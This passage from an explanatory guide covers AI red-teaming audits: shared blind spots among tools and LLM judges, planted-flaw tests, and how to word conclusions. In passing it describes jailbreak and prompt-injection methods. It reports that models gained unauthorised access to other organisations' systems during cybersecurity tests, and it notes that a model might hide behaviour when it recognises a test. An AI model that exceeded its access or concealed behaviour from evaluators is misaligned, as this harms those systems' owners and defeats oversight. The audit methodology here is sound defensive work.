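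But the count of 40 overstates what the analysers found. It includes any vulnerability for which an analyser reported a similar type of problem in the right function, even if the warning was about something else. When two researchers read the warnings, they confirmed only 12 finds. On that count, fuzzers and analysers together missed at least 57 of the 112 vulnerabilities. Twelve finds are also too few to show whether the two methods' finds overlapped less than they would by chance, since only about five would overlap if the methods were independent.

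Even so, the comparison favours adding different kinds of tools over adding more of the same kind. Twelve extra fuzzers found six more vulnerabilities, while five analysers found 30 more on the generous count and up to 12 on the strict one. But the analysers also created a great deal of extra work by producing about 44,000 warnings. An auditor who adds a very different red-teaming tool should likewise expect to spend time on its false alarms.

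### Eleven scanners on one website

Web vulnerability scanners resemble automated red-teaming tools in that they explore a website, send it attacks and judge the responses. People also do this work, called *penetration testing*, with the system owner's permission. For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) built a realistic photo-sharing site with 16 vulnerabilities and ran 11 scanners on it, some free and some costing thousands of dollars.

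Of the 11 scanners, the best found six of the 16 vulnerabilities and the worst found two. All of them missed the same eight. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing any given vulnerability would have been about 2%, and the expected number missed by every scanner would have been less than one. A group of students with average security skills found 15. The one they missed, a way to download high-quality photos without paying, was among the eight that every scanner missed.

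The scanners missed those eight for several reasons:

- **The scanner didn't know the site's rules.** Customers could apply one discount coupon repeatedly until their order was free. To recognise this as a flaw, a tester has to know that a coupon should work only once.
- **The scanner couldn't reach the flaw.** One vulnerability required uploading a picture, which no scanner managed without help. Two managed it after a person had demonstrated the steps, but they still didn't find the vulnerability.
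- **The scanner didn't recognise its own success.** One scanner logged in as an administrator with the username "admin" and the password "admin", but never reported the weak password.

Two AI red-teaming tools can miss the same flaw for unrelated reasons. An attack generator may lack a bank's policy on joint accounts, a harness may be unable to complete a multi-step transaction, and a scorer may overlook a successful attack. Language-model judges can also share errors.

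The students' result agrees with the older study of health record systems, in which manual attacks found the most design flaws. But people may not beat today's tools by the same margin. Doupé and colleagues chose the vulnerabilities themselves, and a group of students' combined finds can't be compared directly with one scanner's. The scanners date from around 2009. An AI agent that can operate a browser should have much less trouble uploading a picture, though it would still need to know or guess the shop's policy on coupons.

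### What is known about auditors who share a tool

None of these studies is direct evidence that a shared tool has caused several auditors to miss the same flaw. Knight and Leveson tested students' programs, Hassler and colleagues tested tools on known flaws, and Doupé and colleagues tested scanners on a site they had built. None of them followed auditors at work or traced a real failure to a shared tool, so the risk to auditors is an inference from how tools behave in laboratories.

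Auditors are most likely to miss the same flaws when they use exactly the same tool. Two auditors who run one version of garak with the same fixed probes and settings will send an assistant the same prompts. The assistant's replies will vary a little, so one auditor may find a flaw that the other misses, but neither will find a flaw that none of the prompts can trigger. Their two reports would look like separate opinions but contain little more evidence than one.

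Separately built tools are less likely to miss the same flaws when the tools differ. Older experiments give good reason to expect some overlap, but auditors can't use them to determine how much two particular AI tools will overlap, because that depends on which flaws are hard for each tool to detect.

Real cases would also be hard to recognise. Someone would have to discover the flaw after the audits, learn which tool and version each auditor had used, and show that a different tool would have found it. Doupé and colleagues note that by 2010 several security standards, including the one for payment cards, required web scanners. Many websites tested under those standards could have had flaws like the coupon one, but people reading a scan report that listed no such flaw would have had no reason to look for one.

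## Choosing a second tool and measuring what it adds

A second tool is most useful if it finds the six planted flaws that the first one missed. Buying from a different company doesn't guarantee this, because the two tools can still share most of their components. The auditor can easily see the overlap by recording who built each component of both tools.

### What two brands can share

| Shared part | What both tools may miss | How to check |
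|---|---|---|
| Attack dataset | Flaws that the published attacks don't trigger | Compare the prompts that each tool saved |
| Harness | Flaws that the harness can't reach | Send an attack that is known to work through each tool |
| Attacking model | Flaws that need an attack this model refuses or fails to write | Look up the model in each tool's settings |
| Judge model | Failures that this model takes for harmless replies | Give both tools the same hand-labelled replies to score |
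| Definition of harm | Behaviour that neither maker counts as a failure | Compare both sets of scoring rules with the audit's criteria |

Many tools include the same published attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists TAP, in which a model keeps refining a jailbreak, among the attacks in Microsoft's PyRIT. garak also has a TAP probe, so an auditor who added PyRIT to garak and mostly ran TAP would largely repeat the same test.

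Tools from different companies can also run on the same model. *SkillSecurer* (2026) compared scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent that check *skills*, the packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. It ran the language-model version of each scanner on Claude Sonnet 5. Using one model is sensible for a comparison, but an auditor who copied the setup would have three scanners that all depend on what that model can detect.

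Two tools can define harm so differently that their findings hardly overlap. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from a public registry. Of the skills that were flagged at all, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the registry. VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry called malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for problems such as instructions that give an agent too much authority, flagged only 14 of those 206 but three quarters of the skills that the registry called suspicious. The registry's verdicts came from a language model, and the researchers work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind the registry, so the figures are weak evidence of which scanner is better. They do show that a scanner often passes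 a skill that another flags only because the two check for different kinds of harm.

Tools that use different definitions can still miss the same problems. *After the Party* (2026) also ran three scanners on agent skills and checked a sample of the results against reference judgments. By its weighted estimate, about 24% of the cases that no scanner flagged should have been flagged.

### Judges from different companies make the same mistakes

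Changing the judge model is the easiest way to make two tools differ, but a judge from another company may not give an independent second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

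Kohli gave each judge a 1 for every mistake and a 0 for every right answer, then calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is:

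effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Their average error is as uncertain as the average error of 2.2 independent judges. The formula comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from interviewing two people in one household than from interviewing two strangers. More judges would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, if *r* stays at 0.391.

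The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

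Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found much the same in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which tested newer models asked to pick the better of two replies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from research on safety training, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60, so the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less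 than the 71% they averaged individually.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. They also found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, particularly those from its own company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. An auditor should therefore avoid using a judge model from the target's developer.

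Most of these tasks were very different from a safety audit. Kohli's sentence pairs were often ambiguous, so some of the "mistakes" were reasonable readings, although the effective number was still only 2.7 on the items where people mostly agreed. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides the closest evidence on jailbreaks. It found that judges' verdicts on the same replies were positively but only moderately correlated. That correlation reflects shared right answers as well as shared mistakes, so it can't be put into the formula. I expect judges to share errors in red-teaming too, but these studies don't show how many.

 

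Mixing strong and weak judges may help more than mixing judges from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' general dataset, the error correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety pairs from 67% to 71%. But on the general pairs, the three leading judges did better without the small ones.

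A judge with a different design doesn't necessarily provide an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two cheap models that return only probabilities, without written reasoning. Ordinary language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and were often no more accurate. But when one of the cheap models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing the uncertain cases to an ordinary judge improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. An auditor can use such a model to save money, but it adds little as a check.

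An auditor with a hand-labelled sample should use it to find the best judge before paying for a panel of judges. If the auditor uses several judges anyway, having a person read every reply that any judge flags is safer than following the majority vote, which can miss a failure that only one judge flagged.

### What the second tool added

Suppose the auditor picks a well-known tool from another company and runs it on the same 20 flawed copies of the assistant, with the same definition of a find. It also finds 14 flaws and misses six:

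| | Second tool found it | Second tool missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool found it | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| First tool missed it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Both tools missed the same four flaws, compared with an expected overlap of 1.8 if their misses were independent. This could be chance, but an overlap of four or more would happen only about 4% of the time if the second tool's six misses were random.

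To get the correlation from the table, the auditor multiplies the two counts on which the tools agree, subtracts the product of the two on which they differ, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

*r* = (4 × 12 − 2 × 2) / √(6 × 14 × 6 × 14) = 44 / 84 ≈ 0.52

The effective number of tools is 2 / (1 + 0.52), or about 1.3. This figure is rough because there were so few flaws. One fewer shared miss would have made it 1.6, and one more would have made it 1.1.

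Together the tools found 16 of the 20 flaws, or 80% (95% confidence interval about 58% to 92%). If the tools' misses had been independent, the expected combined rate would have been 91%. The second tool's maker could truthfully advertise a 70% detection rate, but the tool found only two of the six flaws that the first tool missed.

When both tools report nothing, an auditor who assumes the tools miss flaws independently can underestimate the chance that a flaw is present. If that chance starts at 50% and neither tool reports the flaw falsely, a clean run of the first tool lowers it to 23%, and a clean run of the second lowers it to 17%. An auditor who assumed independence would put it at 8%.

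The combined detection rate is a better guide than the effective number, which ignores how good the tools are. Two tools that each found only two of the 20 flaws could have almost uncorrelated misses and still find at most four flaws between them.

The auditor should also run the first tool again, for about as long as the second one took. Improvised attacks vary between runs, so the first tool might find two of its six missed flaws on another try. In that case, the second tool has added no more than a longer run of the first would have.

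### Estimating the flaws nobody planted

The total number of flaws in a real assistant is unknown, but auditors can roughly estimate it from the overlap between two tools' findings. Biologists use the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) explains it with an example in which researchers catch some rabbits, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a tenth of the population.

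*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. If one tool finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is:

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The auditor can test this formula on the planted flaws because there are known to be 20 of them. Each tool found 14 flaws, including 12 that both found, so the estimated total is 14 × 14 / 12, or about 16. The tools found 16 different flaws between them, so by this estimate almost none are left to find, although four remain.

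The estimate is too low because the second tool found 12 of the 14 flaws the first tool found, or 86%, and the formula assumes that it finds the same share of all other flaws. It found only two of the other six. Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low, and a flaw that neither tool can find has no effect on it. *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* (2013), which estimates the number of bird species in North America, similarly notes that only species that are hard to observe can have been missed in large numbers.

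Tools that look for different things cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Koc and colleagues found that any two of their scanners agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. If two scanners overlapped exactly as often as chance predicts, the formula would count all 67,453 skills in the registry as risky. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two tools seldom raise the same one. The auditor should therefore confirm each finding by hand and use the formula only for flaws that both tools are meant to detect.

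Another version of the method uses many runs instead of two tools. *STADS* (2018), which applies methods for counting species to software testing, estimates the total number of flaws by adding *a*² / (2*b*) to the number found, where *a* is the number that appeared in exactly one run and *b* the number that appeared in exactly two. Suppose 100 runs find 16 flaws, of which four appeared once and two twice. The estimate is 16 + 4² / (2 × 2) = 20. This is generally a lower bound on the total, so it can give an auditor reason to keep looking but is a poor reason to stop.

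### Picking a tool that differs where the first is weakest

The first tool's six misses are the best guide to what the second should do differently. For each one, the auditor can look through the saved conversations for the point where the test failed:

- **No attack resembled the input that triggers the flaw.** The auditor needs a different attack generator, such as one that holds long conversations if the first sends single prompts.
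- **The tool sent a suitable attack, but the flaw didn't appear.** The harness may be at fault, and a second tool that connects to the assistant in the same way would probably fail too.
- **The flaw appeared, but the scorer didn't flag it.** A better scorer can go through the saved replies, with no need for a second tool.

The replacement scorer has to be good at judging the subject of the audit. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. An auditor testing a bank's assistant may do better to write specific rules or have someone who knows the field read the replies.

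The auditor should then choose the candidate that finds the most of those six flaws, even if it finds fewer flaws overall. A tool that found only ten of the 20 flaws, but four of the six that the first tool missed, would bring the combined total to 18. The second tool in the example found 14 but brought the total only to 16.

An auditor who tries several candidates on the same 20 flaws and keeps the best one will overestimate how much it adds, because some of its advantage is luck. Measuring the chosen pair fairly requires testing both tools on new flaws.

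Static analysis offers some evidence for pairing different methods. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) tested tools on 250 small C programs, adding points for flaws found and subtracting points for false alarms. ESBMC, which checks mathematically whether a program can go wrong, scored 661, and CodeQL, which searches code for suspicious patterns, scored 634. Together they scored 814, the best result for any pair of such tools. Pairs that find the same flaws can score less than either tool alone, because their false alarms add up.

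However, a single language model, o3-mini, scored 977 on the same programs. Dubniczky and colleagues warn that language models did worse on longer code, so this result might not hold for real software. Still, an auditor should consider replacing a weak first tool before looking for a second tool to pair with it.

The tools that differ most from the first may need more access to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent look for a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of their test models. The agent found it in one of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in eight of 16 when it could also inspect the model's internal features. An outside auditor would need the developer's permission to inspect those features. Another behaviour they tested was special praise for Anthropic's researchers. No tool that looked inside the model helped find it, but having the model write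 the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model.

It is best to run the two tools separately and compare the results afterwards. The same agent explored less when it could read Petri's summaries, and a tester who starts with the first tool's report could easily explore less too.

### A second tool or more human testing

The auditor could also spend the money on human testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional tester.

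The professionals raised fewer false alarms than ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten submitted only valid findings, while 82% of findings were valid for one version of ARTEMIS and 55% for another. The better version still found nine real vulnerabilities and outscored all but one of the professionals. Its models date from 2025, so newer agents may well do better.

The professionals' findings also overlapped very little. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no individual found more than 13, and most of the vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people. Another tester may therefore add a lot on a large system. The overlap was low partly because the network was too big for anyone to cover in about ten hours, so it would probably be greater on a single assistant.

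People also seem to share fewer errors than language models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. But that study treated whatever most people said as the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct.

People and tools are often good at different things. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks did better than people on most of its challenges, especially those that required systematic search, though people sometimes did better on those that required creativity. In an example from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), human experts missed that the reference solution to a biology problem left out two samples without saying so, but all five language models that checked the solution noticed.

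False alarms can make a second tool more expensive per new flaw than a human tester. Suppose the tool costs $100 to run and flags 120 conversations, and a person paid $60 an hour needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them takes ten hours, so finding the two new flaws costs $700, or $350 per flaw. A tester paid the same rate who finds four of the six flaws in 20 hours costs $1,200, or $300 per flaw. If the tool had found the same two flaws but flagged only 24 conversations, it would have cost $110 per flaw.

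It makes more sense for the auditor to read everything that either tool flags than to count only the flaws that both report. Counting only those would reduce the reading, but the pair would then find 12 of the 20 planted flaws, fewer than either tool alone. It also makes sense to have the human testers look for the kinds of flaw that both tools missed. In the example, both tools missed four planted flaws, and testers who don't know what those are can try to find them.

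## Wording the audit conclusion

Suppose the auditor in the example now runs both tools on the company's real assistant, reads every conversation that either tool flags, and finds that none is a failure. The auditor could truthfully write "We found no serious vulnerabilities", but a customer or an insurer might take this to mean the assistant has none. A sound conclusion also tells readers what the auditor tested and how much the tests were likely to miss.

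### Weak and sound wording

The rate and the comparison in this table use figures from the earlier examples of scorer error.

| Conclusion | Weak wording | Sound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | The tool found a critical data leak. | On November 3, version 4.2 of the assistant gave a tester another customer's order history in three of five attempts. The tester had supplied only that customer's name. |
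| Measured rate | The assistant resisted 90% of attacks. | The tool made 1,000 attacks. People labelled 100 of the responses, and from their labels we estimate that 12.6% of the attacks succeeded (95% confidence interval about 10% to 21%). |
| Comparison | System A is safer than system B, because attacks succeeded 46% of the time on A and 60% on B. | We made the same attacks on both systems, with one try each. After we corrected for the scorer's errors on each system, the estimate was 50% for both. The true difference could be up to about 13 percentage points in either direction. |
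| Clean run | The assistant has no serious vulnerabilities. | Two tools produced no failure that we could confirm. The same tools found 16 of 20 flaws that a colleague had planted in test copies, so they could have missed a real one. We tested only in English. |

The easiest conclusion to defend is one that reports a confirmed failure. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", since one transcript is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. The auditor should describe what happened instead of repeating the tool's label, because a rating such as "critical" is the toolmaker's judgement. Three leaks in five attempts, for example, don't establish how often customers would encounter the problem.

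For a measured rate, the weak wording counts every failure the scorer missed as a successful defence. The interval in the sound wording covers only the uncertainty from labelling 100 of the 1,000 responses. It doesn't cover attacks the tool never made, so the report should describe the attacks it did make alongside the rate.

Comparisons are easy to overstate. If one jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time in a test and another 40%, Chouldechova and colleagues accept this as a description of the test, but they require more evidence before anyone calls the first jailbreak better. Both jailbreaks must also be given the same number of tries.

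Small gaps between scores may also be due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87% is not good evidence that another model is better.

In a June 2026 system card, a developer's report on a new model, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads.) This wording is reasonable because it names the test and its outside maker. Anthropic would need evidence from other kinds of attack to call the model the most resistant to prompt injection in general.

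### What no successes in 300 tries means

An auditor can use a run with no successful attacks to put an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. Suppose a tool makes 300 independent tries and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make it less likely, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

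Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, but warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a treatment is harmless. Readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

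The tries in a red-teaming run are often not independent. By default, garak collects five replies per prompt, so 300 replies come from only 60 prompts. If the replies to each prompt always succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 60 independent tries, and the limit rises to about 5%.

The limit also holds only if the scorer misses nothing. If the scorer catches only 71% of real failures, as in the earlier labelling example, the limit becomes 3 / (300 × 0.71), or about 1.4%. Even this figure is too low if the scorer's misses are concentrated in one type of attack. For example, if the scorer overlooks every harmful reply written as a story, its results provide no limit for attacks that ask for stories. A person could read all 300 short replies, which would largely solve this problem.

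The limit applies only to attacks like those in the run. If all 300 attacks were typed requests in English, the limit doesn't cover requests in Portuguese or instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Ideally, the auditor would define a large set of attacks and draw the 300 from it at random, because the limit would then apply to the whole set.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that was too narrow. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Readers can tell that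 the second result is much stronger than the first because Anthropic described what each search covered.

An attack success rate below 1% may still be too high. If an assistant faced 10,000 such attacks a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 successes a day.

### How likely a flaw is after a clean run

The 1% limit concerns how often attacks succeed, but most readers want to know whether the assistant has a serious flaw. The answer depends partly on how likely a flaw was before the test.

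Suppose the auditor initially put the chance that the assistant had the flaw at 30%, perhaps because about three in ten similar assistants had a flaw of this kind. Out of 1,000 assistants, 300 would have the flaw and 700 would not. All 700 would have clean results, since the auditor reads the flagged conversations and discards false alarms. The first tool found 14 of the 20 planted flaws, so it would miss the flaw in 30% of the 300. Four of the planted flaws were missed by both tools, so together they would miss the flaw in 20% of the 300, compared with 9% if their misses were independent.

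| Clean result from | Flawed assistants with a clean result | All assistants with a clean result | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 300 × 0.30 = 90 | 90 + 700 = 790 | 90 / 790 ≈ 11% |
| Both tools, if their misses are independent | 300 × 0.09 = 27 | 27 + 700 = 727 | 27 / 727 ≈ 4% |
| Both tools, with the measured overlap | 300 × 0.20 = 60 | 60 + 700 = 760 | 60 / 760 ≈ 8% |

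The second tool therefore lowered the chance of a flaw only from 11% to 8%.

These figures depend heavily on the starting estimate:

| Starting estimate | After the first tool | After both, if misses are independent | After both, with the measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 30% | 11% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 23% | 8% | 17% |
| 70% | 41% | 17% | 32% |

Readers may reasonably disagree with the auditor's starting estimate, so it helps to give them a figure that doesn't depend on that estimate. Clean runs of both tools multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.2, the share of planted flaws that both tools missed. An insurer who starts with a 20% probability of a flaw, or odds of 1 to 4, ends with odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%.

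The 0.2 is also uncertain, because with only 20 planted flaws, the two tools' combined detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If the starting estimate is 30%, the chance that a flaw remains is about 15% at the lower detection rate and about 3% at the higher one.

Unrealistic planted flaws could cause a larger error. If the tools together find only 40% of real flaws because these are harder to find than the planted ones, clean runs lower the chance only from 30% to 20%. If the model hides a behaviour whenever it recognises a test, the tools may never find it, and the chance stays at 30%. An auditor who reports the 8% should therefore put the starting estimate beside it and explain how the planted flaws were chosen.

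The calculation also covers only one kind of flaw. Suppose the audit looks for five unrelated kinds, and each still has an 8% chance of being present after clean runs. The assistant then has a 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%, chance of having at least one of them. Auditors can therefore support "the assistant probably doesn't leak order histories" much more easily than "the assistant probably has no serious flaws."

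### What the report must disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge these figures and to repeat the work if they have similar access. For a borrowed tool, the report should cover at least the following:

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | The exact version and settings, the models that wrote the attacks and scored the replies, the number of tries, and how the auditor counted errors |
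| Owner | Who owns and funds each part, and any ties to the company under audit |
| Scorer error | The true and false positive rates on this system, and the number of human labels behind them |
| Planted-flaw results | How many flaws each tool found, how many both missed, how hard the flaws were, and who planted them |
| Changes made | What the auditor changed in the tool, why, and how the results changed |
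| System under audit | The model version, system prompt, filters and test dates |
| What was not tested | The attacks, languages and product features that the audit left out, with the reason for each |
| The company's role | What access it gave or refused, and whether it could edit or block the report |

Official guidance supports much of this list. ISED asks evaluators to report the judge model's version and prompt, and how far people checked its scores. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also asks evaluators who refine a test to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. However, it excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so auditors have to adapt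 it.

Brundage and colleagues want the report to explain why anything was excluded, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access, and to state the auditor's reservations. Neither their list of contents nor ISED's includes the number of known flaws the tool missed. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a clean run means 11% or 23%.

Some details shouldn't be public. A full record of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and publishing the planted flaws would let toolmakers tune their tools to find them. ISED suggests giving the developer the detailed findings, sharing sensitive material with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and giving the public a general description. Brundage and colleagues suggest the company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

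### What published assessments disclose

Older reports on leading models left out much of the context. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside organisations published between October 2023 and February 2025. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it covered each subject. The average was 1.30 for limitations, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid, where 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean that the testing was poor.

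Some reports from 2026 are much more open about access and company influence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assess Anthropic's account of the risks from its models. They say at the start that their review is "relatively lightweight" and draws only on Anthropic's internal report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but made no redactions. This covers the company's role very well. The rows on scorer error and planted flaws don't apply, because they reviewed a document rather than running a tool.

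Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared under different terms. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information, while METR could reveal whether any redactions affected its findings. A reader told only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's report would not know that the terms differed. The conclusion is also a good example of careful wording, because METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the "July 15th models" were low but adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

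Developers have begun to qualify their own clean results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It tells readers to consider that absence alongside the remaining failures, signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring.

When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The institute also disclosed the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt and said it expected better results with a higher limit. An auditor should explain a clean red-teaming run in the same way if most attacks failed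 at an early step, because the later steps went largely untested.

### When the result lapses

The same test shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, including Cooling Tower. The earlier failure was still an accurate result for the version tested, but anyone who cited it as a result for Mythos Preview without specifying the version would have been wrong.

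The conclusion should identify the exact version and the period it covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits its claims to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excludes Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside four companies, gives an assessment window of February 16 to March 16.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and the way customers reach the system. It should also define what counts as a material change. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Staufer and colleagues similarly ask for "obsolescence criteria", such as substantial further training or a new use for the system. For an audit that uses a borrowed tool, reasonable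 rules would be:

| Event | Effect on the conclusion | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes the model, system prompt, filters or connected tools | The clean run and the measured rates no longer apply to the current product | Rerun the tests |
| The toolmaker updates the tool, or the model behind its attacks or scores | The old result still holds for the old tool, but its detection and error rates don't apply to new runs | Repeat the planted-flaw test and relabel a sample before using the new version |
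| Someone finds a fault in the harness or scorer | Results from the affected runs are unreliable | Rescore the saved replies or rerun the attacks, and tell readers |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | The clean run provides no evidence about it | Test it, or add it to the list of exclusions |

A confirmed failure doesn't lapse in the same way. The old version leaked the order history, so the company has to show that the new version doesn't.

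Retesting everything after each small edit would be expensive, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. If the company corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, the auditor could rerun a small set of saved attacks and, if the results are the same, extend the conclusion to the edited system. If the company switches to a new model, the auditor needs to run the full set of tests.

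The auditor may not hear about every change, so the conclusion also needs an end date. The auditor could write: "This conclusion applies to version 4.2 with the settings listed in the appendix. It lapses on June 1, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the version or the settings." The company should agree in the audit contract to report such changes, because customers who rely on the conclusion usually can't see them.

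## Whether to require validated tools and a mix of tools

An auditor may label replies by hand, plant flaws and put an end date on the conclusion. A competitor can skip this work, run a borrowed tool on its default settings, sign a conclusion that looks much the same and charge less. Customers can rarely tell the two audits apart, so careful auditors may lose business unless a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer sets a minimum standard. That standard could require a validated tool, meaning here one that has passed a test on known flaws. It could also require a mix of tools that work in different ways.

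### How other fields test tools for many users

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies, approves firms to scan merchants' systems for weaknesses. NIST tests the software that police use to recover evidence from phones and computers. National accreditation bodies assess laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025.

| | Card-payment scanners | Forensic software | Laboratories |
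|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | PCI SSC | NIST | An accreditation body |
| On what | A simulated customer network with planted flaws | Test cases from a published specification | The lab's methods, staff and records, plus comparisons with other labs |
| How often | Every year | When a committee of users picks the tool | At least every two years, with a full cycle of at most five |
| What passing permits | Selling the scans that card rules require | Nothing, since NIST publishes a report and gives no approval | Issuing accredited results for the methods assessed |

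The card scheme is the closest to what a regulator of red-teaming tools might set up. According to PCI SSC's *Become an ASV*, an applicant scans a test network that contains deliberate vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, then writes up what it found. A council representative also phones beforehand, plays a client and checks whether the applicant can work out which systems to scan, so the exam covers people as well as software. Applicants who fail learn where they fell short and can pay to try again, though after three failures the council may make them wait or turn them away.

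Approval is valuable because the card rules require merchants to have an approved vendor scan their systems at least once every three months. WithPCI's *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed* reproduces this requirement. Merchants can meet some of the standard's other requirements by their own methods, but not this one. The scans cover only internet-facing systems, which PCI SSC (2024) calls the most vulnerable. The standard also requires many merchants to have a penetration test at least once a year, so the card industry already requires two different methods.

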